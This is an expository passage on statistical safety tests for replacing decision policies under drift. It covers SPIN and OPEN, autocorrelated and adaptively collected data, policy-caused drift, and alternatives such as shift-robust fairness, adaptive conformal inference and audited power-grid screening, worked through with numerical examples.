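In the recommender problem, the test that assumes no drift unexpectedly failed more often when drift was slow, with a failure rate of 19.8% at the slowest speed and 11.9% at the fastest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes the scores fluctuate more, which widens the test's confidence intervals, so the test seldom finds enough evidence to replace the baseline. Under slow drift the intervals remain narrow, and the test approves candidates based on outdated records.

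For example, suppose a test set has 900 episodes, and each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = 0.05, the margins of the two bounds add up to 0.039, so a candidate whose average is 0.05 higher than the baseline's passes. But its advantage may have shrunk steadily from 0.12 at the start of the records to −0.02 at the end, in which case the clinic switches to a policy that is already worse. Suppose instead that faster drift makes each policy's performance swing up and down by 0.5 around the same average. The standard deviation rises to 0.46 and the margins add up to 0.061, so the candidate fails.

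The seasonal design may also have contributed. When seasons pass quickly, the records cover many complete cycles, so where they begin and end has little effect on any policy's average. But if the seasons pass slowly, the records may cover only part of a cycle, and that part may have favoured the candidate.

This finding undermines a common defence of tests designed for fixed environments, that slow changes can safely be ignored. In a blog post about the paper, Chandak and colleagues call slow changes "more deceptive". But the experiments do not show which speed is worst. The failure rate was zero without drift, so it must rise to a peak and then fall as the drift gets faster. With only three speeds tested, that peak could be below, at or a little above the slowest. The danger also depends on the length of the record, because a drift too slow to change anything over 900 days is harmless in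 a test that uses 900 days of data.

Protecting against drift reduces the improvement when the environment isn't drifting. In the fixed recommender problem, SPIN gained 0.62, about a quarter less than the 0.85 gained by the test that assumes no drift. Fitting a trend requires estimating more coefficients than taking an average, so forecasts are noisier, intervals are wider, and fewer candidates pass. With a long record, even a straight line has twice the standard error of an average when forecasting the next episode. Users rarely know beforehand whether their environment is drifting, and the alternative had a failure rate of 12% to 20%, so accepting a smaller improvement seems reasonable for medical decisions. It is harder to justify where a bad switch does little harm and can quickly be reversed.

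### The limits its designers state

Chandak's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (2022), repeats these experiments and lists the method's limits. Most of them follow from the assumptions behind a forecast-based guarantee. SPIN does not guarantee safety if performance changes abruptly, if the policy's own actions cause the drift, or if an analyst has to estimate the action probabilities.

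Drift in the simulators may also differ from drift in patients or customers. Chandak suggests replacing the ordinary importance weights with less noisy ones, and the fixed curve with time-series models that follow local changes and allow correlated errors. Wild bootstrap methods exist for some of those models, but the published coverage theorem does not extend to them.

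## When the data depend on one another

The coverage theorem behind SPIN's bounds requires independent episodes, but real episodes can depend on one another in several ways. When an illness lasts for days, one bad day follows another, and the intervals become too narrow. An algorithm may also use early results to choose the policy that collects later ones, but this does little harm if the analysis uses the recorded action probabilities. Finally, a policy's actions may change the environment for later episodes, and the forecast can then be wrong however much data there is.

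### Errors that carry over to the next episode

Suppose the deviations of daily returns from their trend have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days, 0.125 over three, and so on. Because each day's return partly repeats the information in the previous day's, the variance of an average over many days is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be with independent days. An average over 300 days is therefore about as precise as one over 100 independent days.

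An analyst who overlooks this computes a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3. The "95%" interval extends 1.96 of these standard errors to either side, or 1.13 correct standard errors, so it contains the true value only about 74% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its last column is the most relevant to a safety test with α = 0.05, which allows each of its two bounds to fail 2.5% of the time.

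| Correlation from one day to the next | Independent days that 300 days are worth | True coverage of a "95%" interval | True failure rate of a "2.5%" bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 89% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 74% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 33 | 49% | 25.7% |

A longer record does not help, because the interval shrinks but remains too narrow by the same factor. Forecasts from a long record have the same problem, since neighbouring scores have nearly equal multipliers.

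The ordinary wild bootstrap does not correct for it either. Suppose an illness puts a patient's scores 0.2 below the curve for seven days, a total of −1.4. The bootstrap sets the sign of each day's error by a separate coin toss, so in most artificial histories the seven errors largely cancel, leaving a total typically about 0.5 in size. The artificial histories therefore contain hardly any weeks as bad as the real one.

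Dependence between days affects some policies' intervals more than others. In the two-dose example, suppose illness shifts daily returns by a standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.5 from day to day. The baseline collected the data, so its scores are plain returns with little other noise, and its 95% interval covers the true value only 81% of the time. The candidate's importance weights add so much independent noise that illness has little effect, and its interval still covers the true value almost 95% of the time. The main danger is therefore that the upper bound on the baseline is too low. If the candidate produces its own test data in a trial run, its lower bound can be too high for the same reason.

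Carry-over also affects what the interval means for a patient who is ill now. If the latest score was 0.2 below the curve, the next is likely to be about 0.1 below it, and the one after that about 0.05 below. The interval describes only the curve, not these deviations, which matter for a switch tomorrow but hardly at all for one in two weeks.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to average the scores over longer periods. If scores on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, consecutive weekly averages have a correlation of only 0.12, and an interval computed from them has about 92% coverage. But nine months of records yield only 39 weekly averages, which is a small sample for fitting a curve.

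A second remedy is to replace the ordinary variance with the *long-run variance*, the sum of the covariances at every gap between days. In the example, it is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times the ordinary variance. Covariances over long gaps are hard to estimate, so analysts usually give them less weight and ignore those beyond some cut-off. With weights that decline steadily and are zero for gaps longer than four days, coverage rises from 74% to only about 91%, even if the analyst knows each covariance exactly. The basic form of the sum also requires that the covariance between two days depend only on how far apart they are.

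Bootstraps can also preserve dependence. Resampling blocks, which SPIN's designers rejected, is one way, but *ANOVA for High-dimensional Non-stationary Time Series* (2025) notes that classical time-series bootstraps normally require stationarity (the series must behave in the same way throughout). A wild bootstrap can preserve dependence if the random multipliers for neighbouring days are related. *bootUR* (2020), the guide to a statistics package, describes three versions:

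- The **block wild bootstrap** uses one multiplier for a whole block of days, so a bad week stays bad or becomes a good week.
- The **dependent wild bootstrap** draws multipliers that are more alike the closer together the days are.
- The **autoregressive wild bootstrap** computes each multiplier as γ times the previous one plus fresh noise, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2018) proved in *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends* that the autoregressive version works for confidence bands around a smooth trend. A larger γ captures more of the dependence but makes the artificial histories less varied. One rule they suggest gives a γ of about 0.57 for 100 days and 0.77 for 1,000. With 300 days and a daily correlation of 0.5, the rule recovers about two thirds of the long-run variance of an average, so coverage is about 89%. This is much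 better than 74%, but the interval is still only approximate.

The method suits patchy medical records because missing days need no special treatment. Friedrich and colleagues applied it to measurements of ethane in the air above the Swiss Alps, where almost 70% of the days were missing. They allow the trend and the size of the errors to change smoothly, but the trend cannot jump and the pattern of dependence must stay the same. Their bands cover the trend only within the record and become unreliable near its ends. A safety test needs a bound beyond the end of the record, so it would have to combine these multipliers with a curve of known form. Nobody has published a coverage theorem for that combination in policy forecasting.

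Other researchers have relaxed the stationarity requirement further by modifying the dependent wild bootstrap, which was originally a method for stationary series. *Bootstrap-Assisted Unit Root Testing With Piecewise Locally Stationary Errors* (2018) adapts it to errors whose behaviour changes gradually within periods and abruptly between them, and *A Global Wavelet Based Bootstrapped Test of Covariance Stationarity* (2022) extends a blockwise version to non-stationary sequences. According to *Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the original method was designed mainly for linear combinations of observations, such as averages. That restriction matters little here, because a least-squares forecast is a linear combination of the scores.

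All of these remedies are approximations that improve as the record grows. A user who wants a guarantee for a finite record can use concentration bounds for *mixing* data, in which the dependence between two episodes fades as the gap between them grows. A standard proof divides the record into blocks of, for example, ten days. It treats the odd-numbered blocks as independent of one another, since ten days separate them, and does the same with the even-numbered blocks. The failure probability then increases by an amount that depends on the number of blocks and on how much dependence remains after a ten-day gap.

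This method takes much more data. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.02 took 3,745 independent episodes with Hoeffding's inequality. With ten-day blocks it takes about 92,000, even if no dependence remains after the gap. The user also has to supply a limit on the remaining dependence, which one record cannot establish because a condition that lasts for months may not have occurred yet. The usual versions of this method also assume stationarity. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) acknowledges that without stationarity and mixing, it is hard to say how fast the error of an estimate from a single long record shrinks.

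Carry-over can also mislead the user about the trend, because a run of bad days looks much like the start of a decline. Analysts often choose how flexible a curve should be by leaving out one day at a time and predicting it from the rest. Friedrich and colleagues cite a proof that this method systematically chooses curves that are too wiggly when errors are positively correlated, because the missing day's neighbours tend to have similar errors. They recommend leaving out the neighbours too. For a forecast, an overly wiggly curve matters more than the width of the interval, since it can go in almost any direction after the last record.

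### Data that earlier data helped to collect

Many systems change their behaviour as results come in. SPIN does so every time a candidate passes, and *bandit algorithms* shift gradually towards the actions that seem to work. The policy that collects later episodes then depends on earlier results, so the episodes are not independent even if the environment never changes.

Plain averages of such data become biased. Suppose a treatment succeeds half the time, and a clinic tries it on one patient, then on a second only if the first treatment succeeds. The recorded success rate is 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.25, so it averages 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. The average is too low because the clinic stops collecting data after an early failure, so later successes can't offset it.

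Importance weighting removes this bias if the system records the probabilities it used. The weight for the next episode uses the probabilities in force at that moment, so the error in the weighted return has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier. Statisticians call such errors *martingale differences*, after a model of a fair game in which a player's expected gain on the next round is always zero.

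Martingale differences can depend on one another. For example, a bad week may lead the algorithm to explore less, which makes next week's scores noisier. But the differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it is for independent errors. A version of the central limit theorem also applies to them. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) restates the theorem's two conditions: the total of the variances, each computed given the past, must settle close to its expected value, and no single term may dominate the sum.

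The condition on the variances can fail when two actions are equally good, because chance then decides which one a bandit algorithm comes to prefer. Suppose both doses always return 0.5 and the candidate always gives the high dose. The variance of the candidate's daily score is 0.03 if the algorithm has come to give the high dose with probability 0.9, but 2.25 if it has come to prefer the low dose and gives the high one with probability 0.1. The total variance therefore depends on chance early results and does not settle. *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017) finds that many examples of interest violate a condition of this kind. A common response, used in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), is to give each observation a further weight that evens out the variances.

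Exploration must also not fade too quickly. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) lets the smallest action probability in round t fall as fast as t^(−a), for any a below 1. Earlier results for the value of a fixed policy mostly required a ≤ 1/2. After 10,000 rounds, a = 1/2 allows a probability as low as 1 in 100, while a = 0.9 allows about 1 in 4,000.

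Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the gap between the best policy in some class and a baseline, which is close to what a safety test measures. They repeatedly learn a policy from all the data so far and score it against the baseline on the next observation, giving less weight to later rounds in which the algorithm explored little. Each score comes from an observation not used to choose the policy, so the errors are again martingale differences and there is no need to set data aside for the test. When they applied the method to an experiment with job assistance for refugees in Jordan, they confirmed that personalised assistance helped the Syrian participants, though their estimates were generally more cautious than those in the original analysis.

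The method does not protect against drift, because it assumes participants are drawn from one fixed population. It also handles only one decision per person. Its interval is for the best policy in the class, which may be better than the one the user deploys.

Adaptive collection seems a fairly mild problem for SPIN. The multipliers in a forecast depend only on the episode numbers, so the forecast's error is still a weighted sum of martingale differences, as long as the environment's own deviations can't be predicted from the past. *A Max-Correlation White Noise Test for Weakly Dependent Time Series* (2016) notes that the ordinary wild bootstrap is also meant for such errors. However, SPIN's published proof assumes independence, so it doesn't cover adaptively collected data.

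The argument also requires that the candidate not depend on the test data, but adaptive collection lets those data influence it indirectly. A test result determines which policy runs next, that policy collects new search data, and SPIN uses those data to choose the next candidate. If SPIN then tests this candidate on the old test episodes, it is using data that influenced the candidate's selection. Using fresh test data would remove this dependence.

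### When the policy causes the drift

In their paper on active drift, Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that does a task once a day, either by walking, which earns 8, or by running, which earns 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers all later returns from both walking and running. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1%. On any day, running still earns 25% more than walking would. But a robot that always runs earns less on day 24 than one that has always walked, and after 48 days it has also earned less in total. Similar effects occur when people tire of an app's suggestions or when a large trader's orders move prices.

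A method that attributes wear to outside causes will choose running every day. This error can also make a safety test completely ineffective. Suppose the baseline runs on one day in twenty and the candidate runs every day. With the robot's present condition set at 1, the baseline now averages 8.1 and the candidate 10. The robot seldom ran in the recorded data, so it wore slowly, and the trends for both policies fall by only about 0.05% a day.

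| Performance on the 30th day from now | Forecast from past trend | True value if the policy runs from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (runs 1 day in 20) | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| Candidate (always runs) | 9.86 | 7.47 |

The candidate passes the test even though it is worse than the baseline. More data makes the test more likely to pass it, so the test's failure probability approaches 100% instead of 5%. The forecast for the baseline is right because the baseline caused the wear in the records. A trial run of the candidate would reveal the wear it causes.

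Active drift also changes what the guarantee compares. The environment in episode k+h then depends on which policy has been running since episode k, whereas under passive drift it is the same for both policies. The test therefore has to forecast each policy's performance in the sequence of environments that running it would produce.

### How OPEN estimates the change

For this problem, Chandak and colleagues propose OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains). Its main assumption is that performance may change, but the way it changes is fixed. The distribution of a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in this episode and on the policy in use now. For the robot, this means that on any day, a candidate that would earn 10 that day will earn 9.9 the next day if the robot runs, and 10 if it walks.

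The assumption allows jumps if they follow a pattern. It also covers trends that rise and fall if the method uses several past values, since a single value does not show whether the trend is rising or falling. It fails when damage builds up unseen, as in Chandak and colleagues' example of a motor that wears without any effect on performance until it breaks. This may be the most worrying case for safety, because the past scores give no warning.

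The records contain the changes that the behaviour policy caused, but OPEN needs those that the candidate would cause, so it corrects the data twice. It first uses importance weighting, as usual, to estimate what the candidate would have scored in episode i+1. It then multiplies that estimate by the importance weight of episode i to correct for how the actions in that episode affected the environment.

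Suppose the behaviour policy runs with probability 0.2 and the candidate always runs. The weight is 5 on a running day and 0 on a walking day. After a day in new condition, the candidate's performance averages 0.2 × 9.9 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.98 in the records. With the second weight, the average is 0.2 × 5 × 9.9 = 9.9, the correct value for a robot that ran. The second weight also makes the estimate noisier, because only pairs of consecutive running days now count, and these make up 4% of the record.

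**Noisy inputs.** The next step is a regression that predicts each score from the previous one. The forecasts in earlier sections used the episode number as input, which is known exactly. Here the input is an estimate, which causes a bias that more data cannot remove.

The candidate's true performance is close to 10, but its score is about 50 on a running day and 0 on a walking day, which gives a standard deviation of 20. The best prediction of tomorrow's score is nearly 10 whatever today's score is, so the fitted relation must be weak. If we leave out the second weight for now, least squares through the origin multiplies the true ratio by 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2. It therefore forecasts an overnight fall of about 80%, when it should forecast nearly unchanged performance. The noisier the inputs, the closer the estimated ratio is to zero.

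**The previous score as an instrument.** Economists deal with noisy inputs by using an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the true input but not to its noise. OPEN can use the previous episode's score. Performance persists from one episode to the next, so the previous score helps predict current performance. Chandak and colleagues prove that the previous score is uncorrelated with the noise in the current one, even though the episodes depend on one another. The method first predicts each score from the previous one, which filters out noise, and then uses these predictions as inputs to the main regression.

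If Sᵢ is the candidate's score in episode i and Wᵢ is that episode's importance weight, the two steps together estimate the ratio as

Σ Sᵢ₋₁WᵢSᵢ₊₁ / Σ Sᵢ₋₁Sᵢ

In the robot example, the terms average about 98 in the numerator and 99 in the denominator, which gives the correct ratio of 0.99. Without Wᵢ, the ratio would be 0.998, which reflects the slower wear under the behaviour policy.

The paper's formula may overstate the bias in some cases, because its derivation treats the noise in the input and the noise in the doubly weighted target as unrelated, although both contain the weight of episode i. In this toy example, the shared weight would cancel the bias entirely, but that cancellation depends on the details, so the instrument is still the safer choice.

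It is also demanding, because the numerator is non-zero only when the robot runs on three days in a row, which happens about 16 times in 2,000 days. Chandak and colleagues found that the previous score was too weak an instrument in practice, so they replaced it with the raw return and a less noisy weighted estimate. As in the weighted version of Prognosticator, they also weight the regression's squared errors instead of the scores. They prove that the estimated ratio converges to the true ratio if the relation is linear.

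To forecast further ahead, OPEN uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors grow. With a ratio of 0.99, performance after 30 episodes is 74% of its present level, while with 0.98 it is 55%.

### Tests of OPEN against methods for passive drift

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and on the car (active drift), diabetes (passive drift) and air-ambulance (hybrid drift) simulators described earlier. In each trial, OPEN had to predict the candidate's average performance over the next 200 episodes from 2,000 recorded ones. They ran 30 trials at each speed of drift and used the average of 30 simulated futures as the true value.

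The comparison methods were the weighted version of Prognosticator, a weighted average of all past data, and the same average over only the latest 400 episodes. The average of all the data did well without drift, but its bias grew with faster drift. Prognosticator tracked the changes better, and OPEN usually had a smaller bias than either. In one run with the robot, the candidate's performance declined slowly in the recorded data, where the robot mostly walked. OPEN correctly predicted a faster decline after deployment.

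More surprisingly, OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes problem, where the second correction is not needed. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's Fourier curves, which miss the trend with too few waves and extrapolate wildly with too many. If they are right, OPEN's advantage on the other problems may also come partly from its forecasting method rather than its handling of active drift.

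OPEN's predictions were sometimes very noisy under fast drift. Shimizu and colleagues object that OPEN, like Prognosticator, still estimates past performance before forecasting future performance, and so has the limitations of both stages. The simulators were also favourable in that wear accumulated steadily and affected the scores from the start.

### The missing confidence interval

OPEN proves that its estimates converge but gives no confidence interval, so it cannot provide a safety test on its own. Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. They add that a practitioner may face a hard choice between methods that give intervals but assume a fixed environment and a method that suits a changing environment but gives no intervals. SPIN does give intervals, but only for passive drift.

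SPIN's bootstrap would be hard to apply to OPEN, because it varies the scores while holding the regression's inputs fixed, and OPEN's inputs are themselves past scores. When the instrument is weak, the denominator of the estimated ratio can come close to zero, which makes the estimate's distribution far more erratic than the usual approximations suggest.

Researchers have since found guarantees for simpler problems of the same kind. They use the term *performativity* when deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a single threshold. For example, a bank might automatically approve loan applications whose predicted chance of repayment meets the threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants adapt to the threshold, so the bank cannot tell from past data how a new one would perform.

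Their procedure starts from a threshold so strict that it causes no loss, and relaxes it in steps. At each step it collects fresh data under the current threshold and considers a looser one. It moves only as far as this sum stays within the permitted loss:

estimated loss + margin for chance + τ × (size of the step)

The last term allows for the applicants' reaction, and τ must be at least as large as the strongest reaction possible. Suppose the permitted loss is 0.30 and the bank considers lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. If the loss estimated from current data is 0.12, the margin is 0.03 and τ is 1.4, the sum is 0.12 + 0.03 + 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.29, so the step is allowed. With probability at least 1 − α, the loss stays within the limit at every threshold the bank uses along the way, even with finite samples.

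Li and colleagues tested the procedure on real credit records with simulated reactions, using 2,000 cases per step, α = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.30. The procedure kept the loss within the limit whenever τ was large enough, and for some smaller values too. But the user has to choose τ from knowledge of the field, since nobody can observe the reaction to a threshold before using it. The model also assumes that the population's behaviour depends only on the current threshold, so the guarantee does not cover wear, fatigue or other effects that accumulate under a fixed policy, such as the steady decline of a robot's motors with daily use.

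*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives confidence regions for models that developers retrain repeatedly on data that earlier versions influenced. Each new version's error combines chance error in the latest data with error inherited from the previous version, which shaped those data. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and an error in one version shifts the next by 0.8 times as much. After many rounds, the variance of the error is 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times the variance from the latest data alone. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the inherited error would have only 76% coverage.

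Gao and colleagues found this kind of undercoverage in their experiments, and it persisted after repeated retraining. However, their confidence regions are for a model's parameters, such as a credit cut-off, and become exact only as the sample in each round grows. A safety test needs a lower bound on the future return of a policy not yet deployed. No method published by late 2026 appears to provide one when the policy causes drift that builds up over time.

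## Guarantees that do not need a forecast

A forecast-based test depends on a curve that nobody can check beyond the last record. Some methods avoid the curve by assuming a limit on how far the environment may change and preparing for the worst change within that limit. Others correct their errors as results arrive, or test the policy on data from the deployment. Each replaces the forecast with a different assumption, and several also give weaker guarantees.

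### Guarding against every population mix

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* why a limit on drift can be more useful than a model of it. A lender, for example, may be unable to model how loan applicants will react to a new lending rule. But if the lender has an upper limit on how much future applicants will differ from past ones, it can compute the worst result over all populations within that limit. The result will be no worse than this whatever causes the drift, including the lending rule itself, as long as the limit holds.

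*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into a Seldonian algorithm called Shifty. Shifty allows for changes in who is served, but it assumes that people within each group behave as they did in the records. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) calls changes in who is served demographic shift.

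The user states a range for each group's share after deployment. Like other Seldonian algorithms, Shifty tests its candidate on separate data, but it computes its bound for the worst mix of groups within the stated ranges. If the actual mix after deployment lies within those ranges, the model will satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − α.

The same reasoning works for a policy. In the earlier walking-app example, the candidate policy scored 0.7 with healthy adults and 0.4 with hypertensive ones. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60 and 0.45. If a share s of users is healthy, the candidate's advantage is 0.1s − 0.05(1 − s), or 0.15s − 0.05, which is positive when more than a third of users are healthy. With a margin of 0.02 to allow for chance, the candidate passes if the share is at least 47%. Someone who expects a share between 50% and 80% would deploy it, but someone who also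 allows for 40% would not.

Giguere and colleagues tested a version of Shifty based on Student's t-test, using records of university entrance exams and students' later results. Under demographic shift, the models it trained avoided unfair bias, unlike those trained by existing methods.

In a later comparison, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) found that this protection can reduce accuracy. They trained classifiers on Californian survey data to predict income and evaluated them in 11 other states. Shifty's accuracy was 0.651, compared with 0.751 for a classifier with no fairness constraint. On COMPAS, another standard data set, Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 0.5. On the smaller data sets, up to half of Shifty's runs at a given setting returned no solution, and the comparison excluded those runs.

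Taturyan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their figures also show that Shifty, though less accurate, met the fairness limit on average. The permitted gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions was 0.01. Shifty's average gap was 0.006, while the other constrained methods, including theirs, had gaps of 0.040 to 0.079. Part of Shifty's success may be trivial, however, because a classifier that gives almost everyone the same answer has almost no gap. Shifty seems to have come close to doing this in the worst state, where its rate of positive predictions was 0.40 away from the target.

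### Paying for a shift in confidence or in margin

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most d, an event with 95% probability under the old distribution has at least 95% − d probability under the new one.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) applies this to software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution to an optimization problem. Its rule stops with a nearly optimal solution with probability at least 1 − α on problems like those used for calibration, and at least 1 − α − d on problems from a shifted distribution. With α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the guarantee falls from 95% to 92%.

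To keep a 95% guarantee under a shift of 0.03, a user can calibrate for 98%. With 100 calibration problems, the highest level the method can guarantee is 100/101, or about 99%, which is enough for a shift of about 0.04. No amount of data can preserve the 95% guarantee under a shift of 0.05 or more. Shifts that large are plausible. If the share of healthy users falls from 80% to 50% and nothing else changes, the shift can be as large as 0.30, which reduces a 95% guarantee to 65%.

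That guarantee concerns a single new case, but a policy's performance is an average, so a safety test can account for the shift with a wider margin. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the distribution of a policy's returns shifts by at most d, its performance changes by at most d. The test can keep its 95% confidence if it requires the candidate's lower bound to exceed the baseline's upper bound by 2d, because the shift might lower the candidate's performance by d and raise the baseline's by d. With d = 0.03, the extra margin is 0.06, so the test would reject many useful improvements.

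Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, use a margin of this kind for restocking decisions. Customers' demand rarely depends on the shop's ordering rule, so if the records include unmet demand, an analyst can replay them under any rule and calculate its cost. This removes the need for importance weights. A language model writes candidate rules as short programs and revises them after seeing the replay results. A candidate can replace the reference rule, which is the one the manager would otherwise use, only if

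average saving in replay − B√(2 ln(2N/α)/m) ≥ ξ

Here m is the number of replayed stretches of demand, B is the largest possible saving or loss on one of them, and N is the largest number of comparisons the search can make. The last term, ξ, is a limit on how much average savings can differ between the replay and the next period. Suppose the replay shows a saving of 10% and the margin for chance is 4 percentage points. The remaining 6 points cover a ξ of 5 points but not one of 8. If the limit ξ holds and the confidence bounds are valid, the deployed rule's expected cost in the next period is no higher than the reference rule's, with probability at least 1 − α.

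The second of these conditions is doubtful. Correcting for N = 125 comparisons widens the margin by only about half when α = 0.05, but this correction is meant for candidates that don't depend on the test data. Huang and colleagues assume that the bounds remain valid during an adaptive search, and derive this from conditions on how the replay data are sampled. In their experiments, the language model repeatedly revised its rules on the same 100 days of demand, so the search did use the test data.

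InvEvolve beat the best of five standard ordering rules in 25 of 30 synthetic test cases, up from 13 before its language model was specially trained. On real retail data, it won 67% of the time. These figures show that the search finds good rules, but they don't measure how often a deployed rule was worse than the reference, which is what the guarantee limits.

### Correcting the error rate as results arrive

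Gibbs and Candès (2021) took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction. Under drift, an interval calibrated for 5% misses may miss far more often, so their method adjusts the level it calibrates for after every outcome:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(α − errₜ)

Here aₜ is the current level, η is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.0475, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0025. If the level falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The level therefore stays between −η and 1 + η.

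This limits the number of misses, because the total change in the level over T steps is η times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It follows that

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + η)/(ηT)

If a₁ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.02 after 1,000 days, so between 3% and 7% of the intervals miss. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, however the environment drifts.

The bound gives no protection on any particular day. Starting from a level of 0.05, the method with η = 0.005 can miss 11 times in a row before its interval widens to include everything. With η = 0.05 it can miss only twice in a row, but it then needs about 18 days of hits before its intervals become informative again.

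Adaptive conformal inference is also hard to use as a safety test. It requires checking after each step whether the interval contained the true value. This is possible for a single day's return but not for a policy's performance, which is an average return that nobody observes directly. The candidate policy also has to run before its errors can appear, so it may harm patients before the method adjusts.

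### Mixing the candidate with a safe policy

Conformal policy control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, keeps a candidate policy close to a safe one by capping the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities (the likelihood ratio). It enforces the cap by *rejection sampling*, which draws proposed actions and discards some of them.

A simple sampler of this kind shows how it works. In the two-dose example, the safe policy gives the high dose with probability 0.2 and the candidate gives it with probability 0.6, a ratio of 3. With a cap of 1.5, the system accepts every low dose the candidate proposes but only half of the high doses, and draws again after a rejection. It ends up giving the high dose with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With a cap of 3 it would follow the candidate exactly, and with a cap of 0.5 it would follow the safe policy. (Drawing again raises the final ratio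 to about 2.1, so the calibration has to use the resulting probabilities rather than the cap itself.)

The calibration estimates the loss at each cap from the safe policy's data, using importance weights. It starts with the strictest cap and loosens it only while a cautious estimate of the loss stays within the user's limit. Simply choosing the loosest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance, which is the same problem as testing many candidates on the same records.

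Conformal policy control guarantees that the expected loss, averaged over calibrations, will not exceed the limit, whereas a Seldonian test gives a high-probability bound. It works with finite data and any bounded loss, provided that changing one calibration record has little effect on the result. When Prinster and colleagues used it to design biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer evaluations on designs that could not be made.

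The only policy-caused shift that the method accounts for is the change in the policy's actions. It assumes a stationary environment, so it does not cover active drift, such as a robot wearing out its motors.

### Auditing the deployment itself

Collecting data after a shift has happened is the most direct way to avoid guessing about it. Manoharan (2026) makes this argument for power grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Grid operators want to know whether the loss of any single line would overload the others. Fully simulating every possible outage takes too long to repeat after each control action, so operators use a quick score to skip outages that look safe. The score can become misleading when a new controller runs the grid differently.

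On a test grid with 1,354 nodes, a threshold calibrated on past data failed after such a change. Of the outages it skipped, 67% would have caused overloads, although the limit was 15%. Adaptive conformal inference could not bring that rate below about 50%, because under heavy load 97% of the dangerous outages received a score that indicated no overload.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gibbs and Candès, which assumes that a setting that cannot miss is always available. The rate here counts only skipped outages, so skipping none would add no correct decisions to offset earlier mistakes.

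Manoharan's method repeats the following steps for every control decision:

1. Score all the outages with the quick method.
2. Choose a random sample of outages, whatever their scores, and simulate each one fully.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, use the sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the overload rate among outages below it. Loosen the threshold until the bound exceeds the permitted rate, and keep the last threshold that passed.
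4. Simulate every outage above the threshold and skip the remaining unsampled ones.

With probability at least 1 − α, the overload rate among all outages below the threshold is within the permitted limit. Some of these outages were in the sample, so the rate among those that nobody simulated can be slightly higher. If the sample included a fifth of the outages below the threshold, a 15% limit for the whole group becomes an 18.75% limit for the unsimulated ones. The guarantee needs no assumption about drift, because the current outages are a fixed list and only the choice of sample is random. A poor score makes the method simulate more outages but doesn't make it unsafe.

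The sample can be small. If none of the sampled outages below the threshold causes an overload, the method needs only enough of them, n, to satisfy (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ α, where b is the permitted overload rate. With α = 0.1, this means 15 outages for a permitted rate of 15% and 45 for a rate of 5%.

With α = 0.1, the overload rate exceeded the limit in 5.8% of repeated trials on one grid and in none on the other two. The method usually avoided 29% to 75% of the simulations. When Manoharan replaced the usual controller on one grid with a cheaper, less cautious one, the overload rate was 16.6% with the old threshold and 4.3% with the audited method. But the audited method simulated 84% of the outages, so it saved little work when conditions had changed most.

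Unlike most users of safety tests, grid operators have a trusted simulator in which they can find the danger before anyone is harmed. In medicine, auditing a candidate policy usually means trying it on real patients. To show with 95% confidence that the policy harms at most 5% of patients, a clinic would need to try it on 59 randomly chosen patients and find no harm in any of them. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would need 2,995. The result also applies only to the population and period that the clinic sampled. Using it to justify treatment next month would again require an assumption about how next month will differ.

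### How the promises compare

| Method | What must be true | Promise | When it holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
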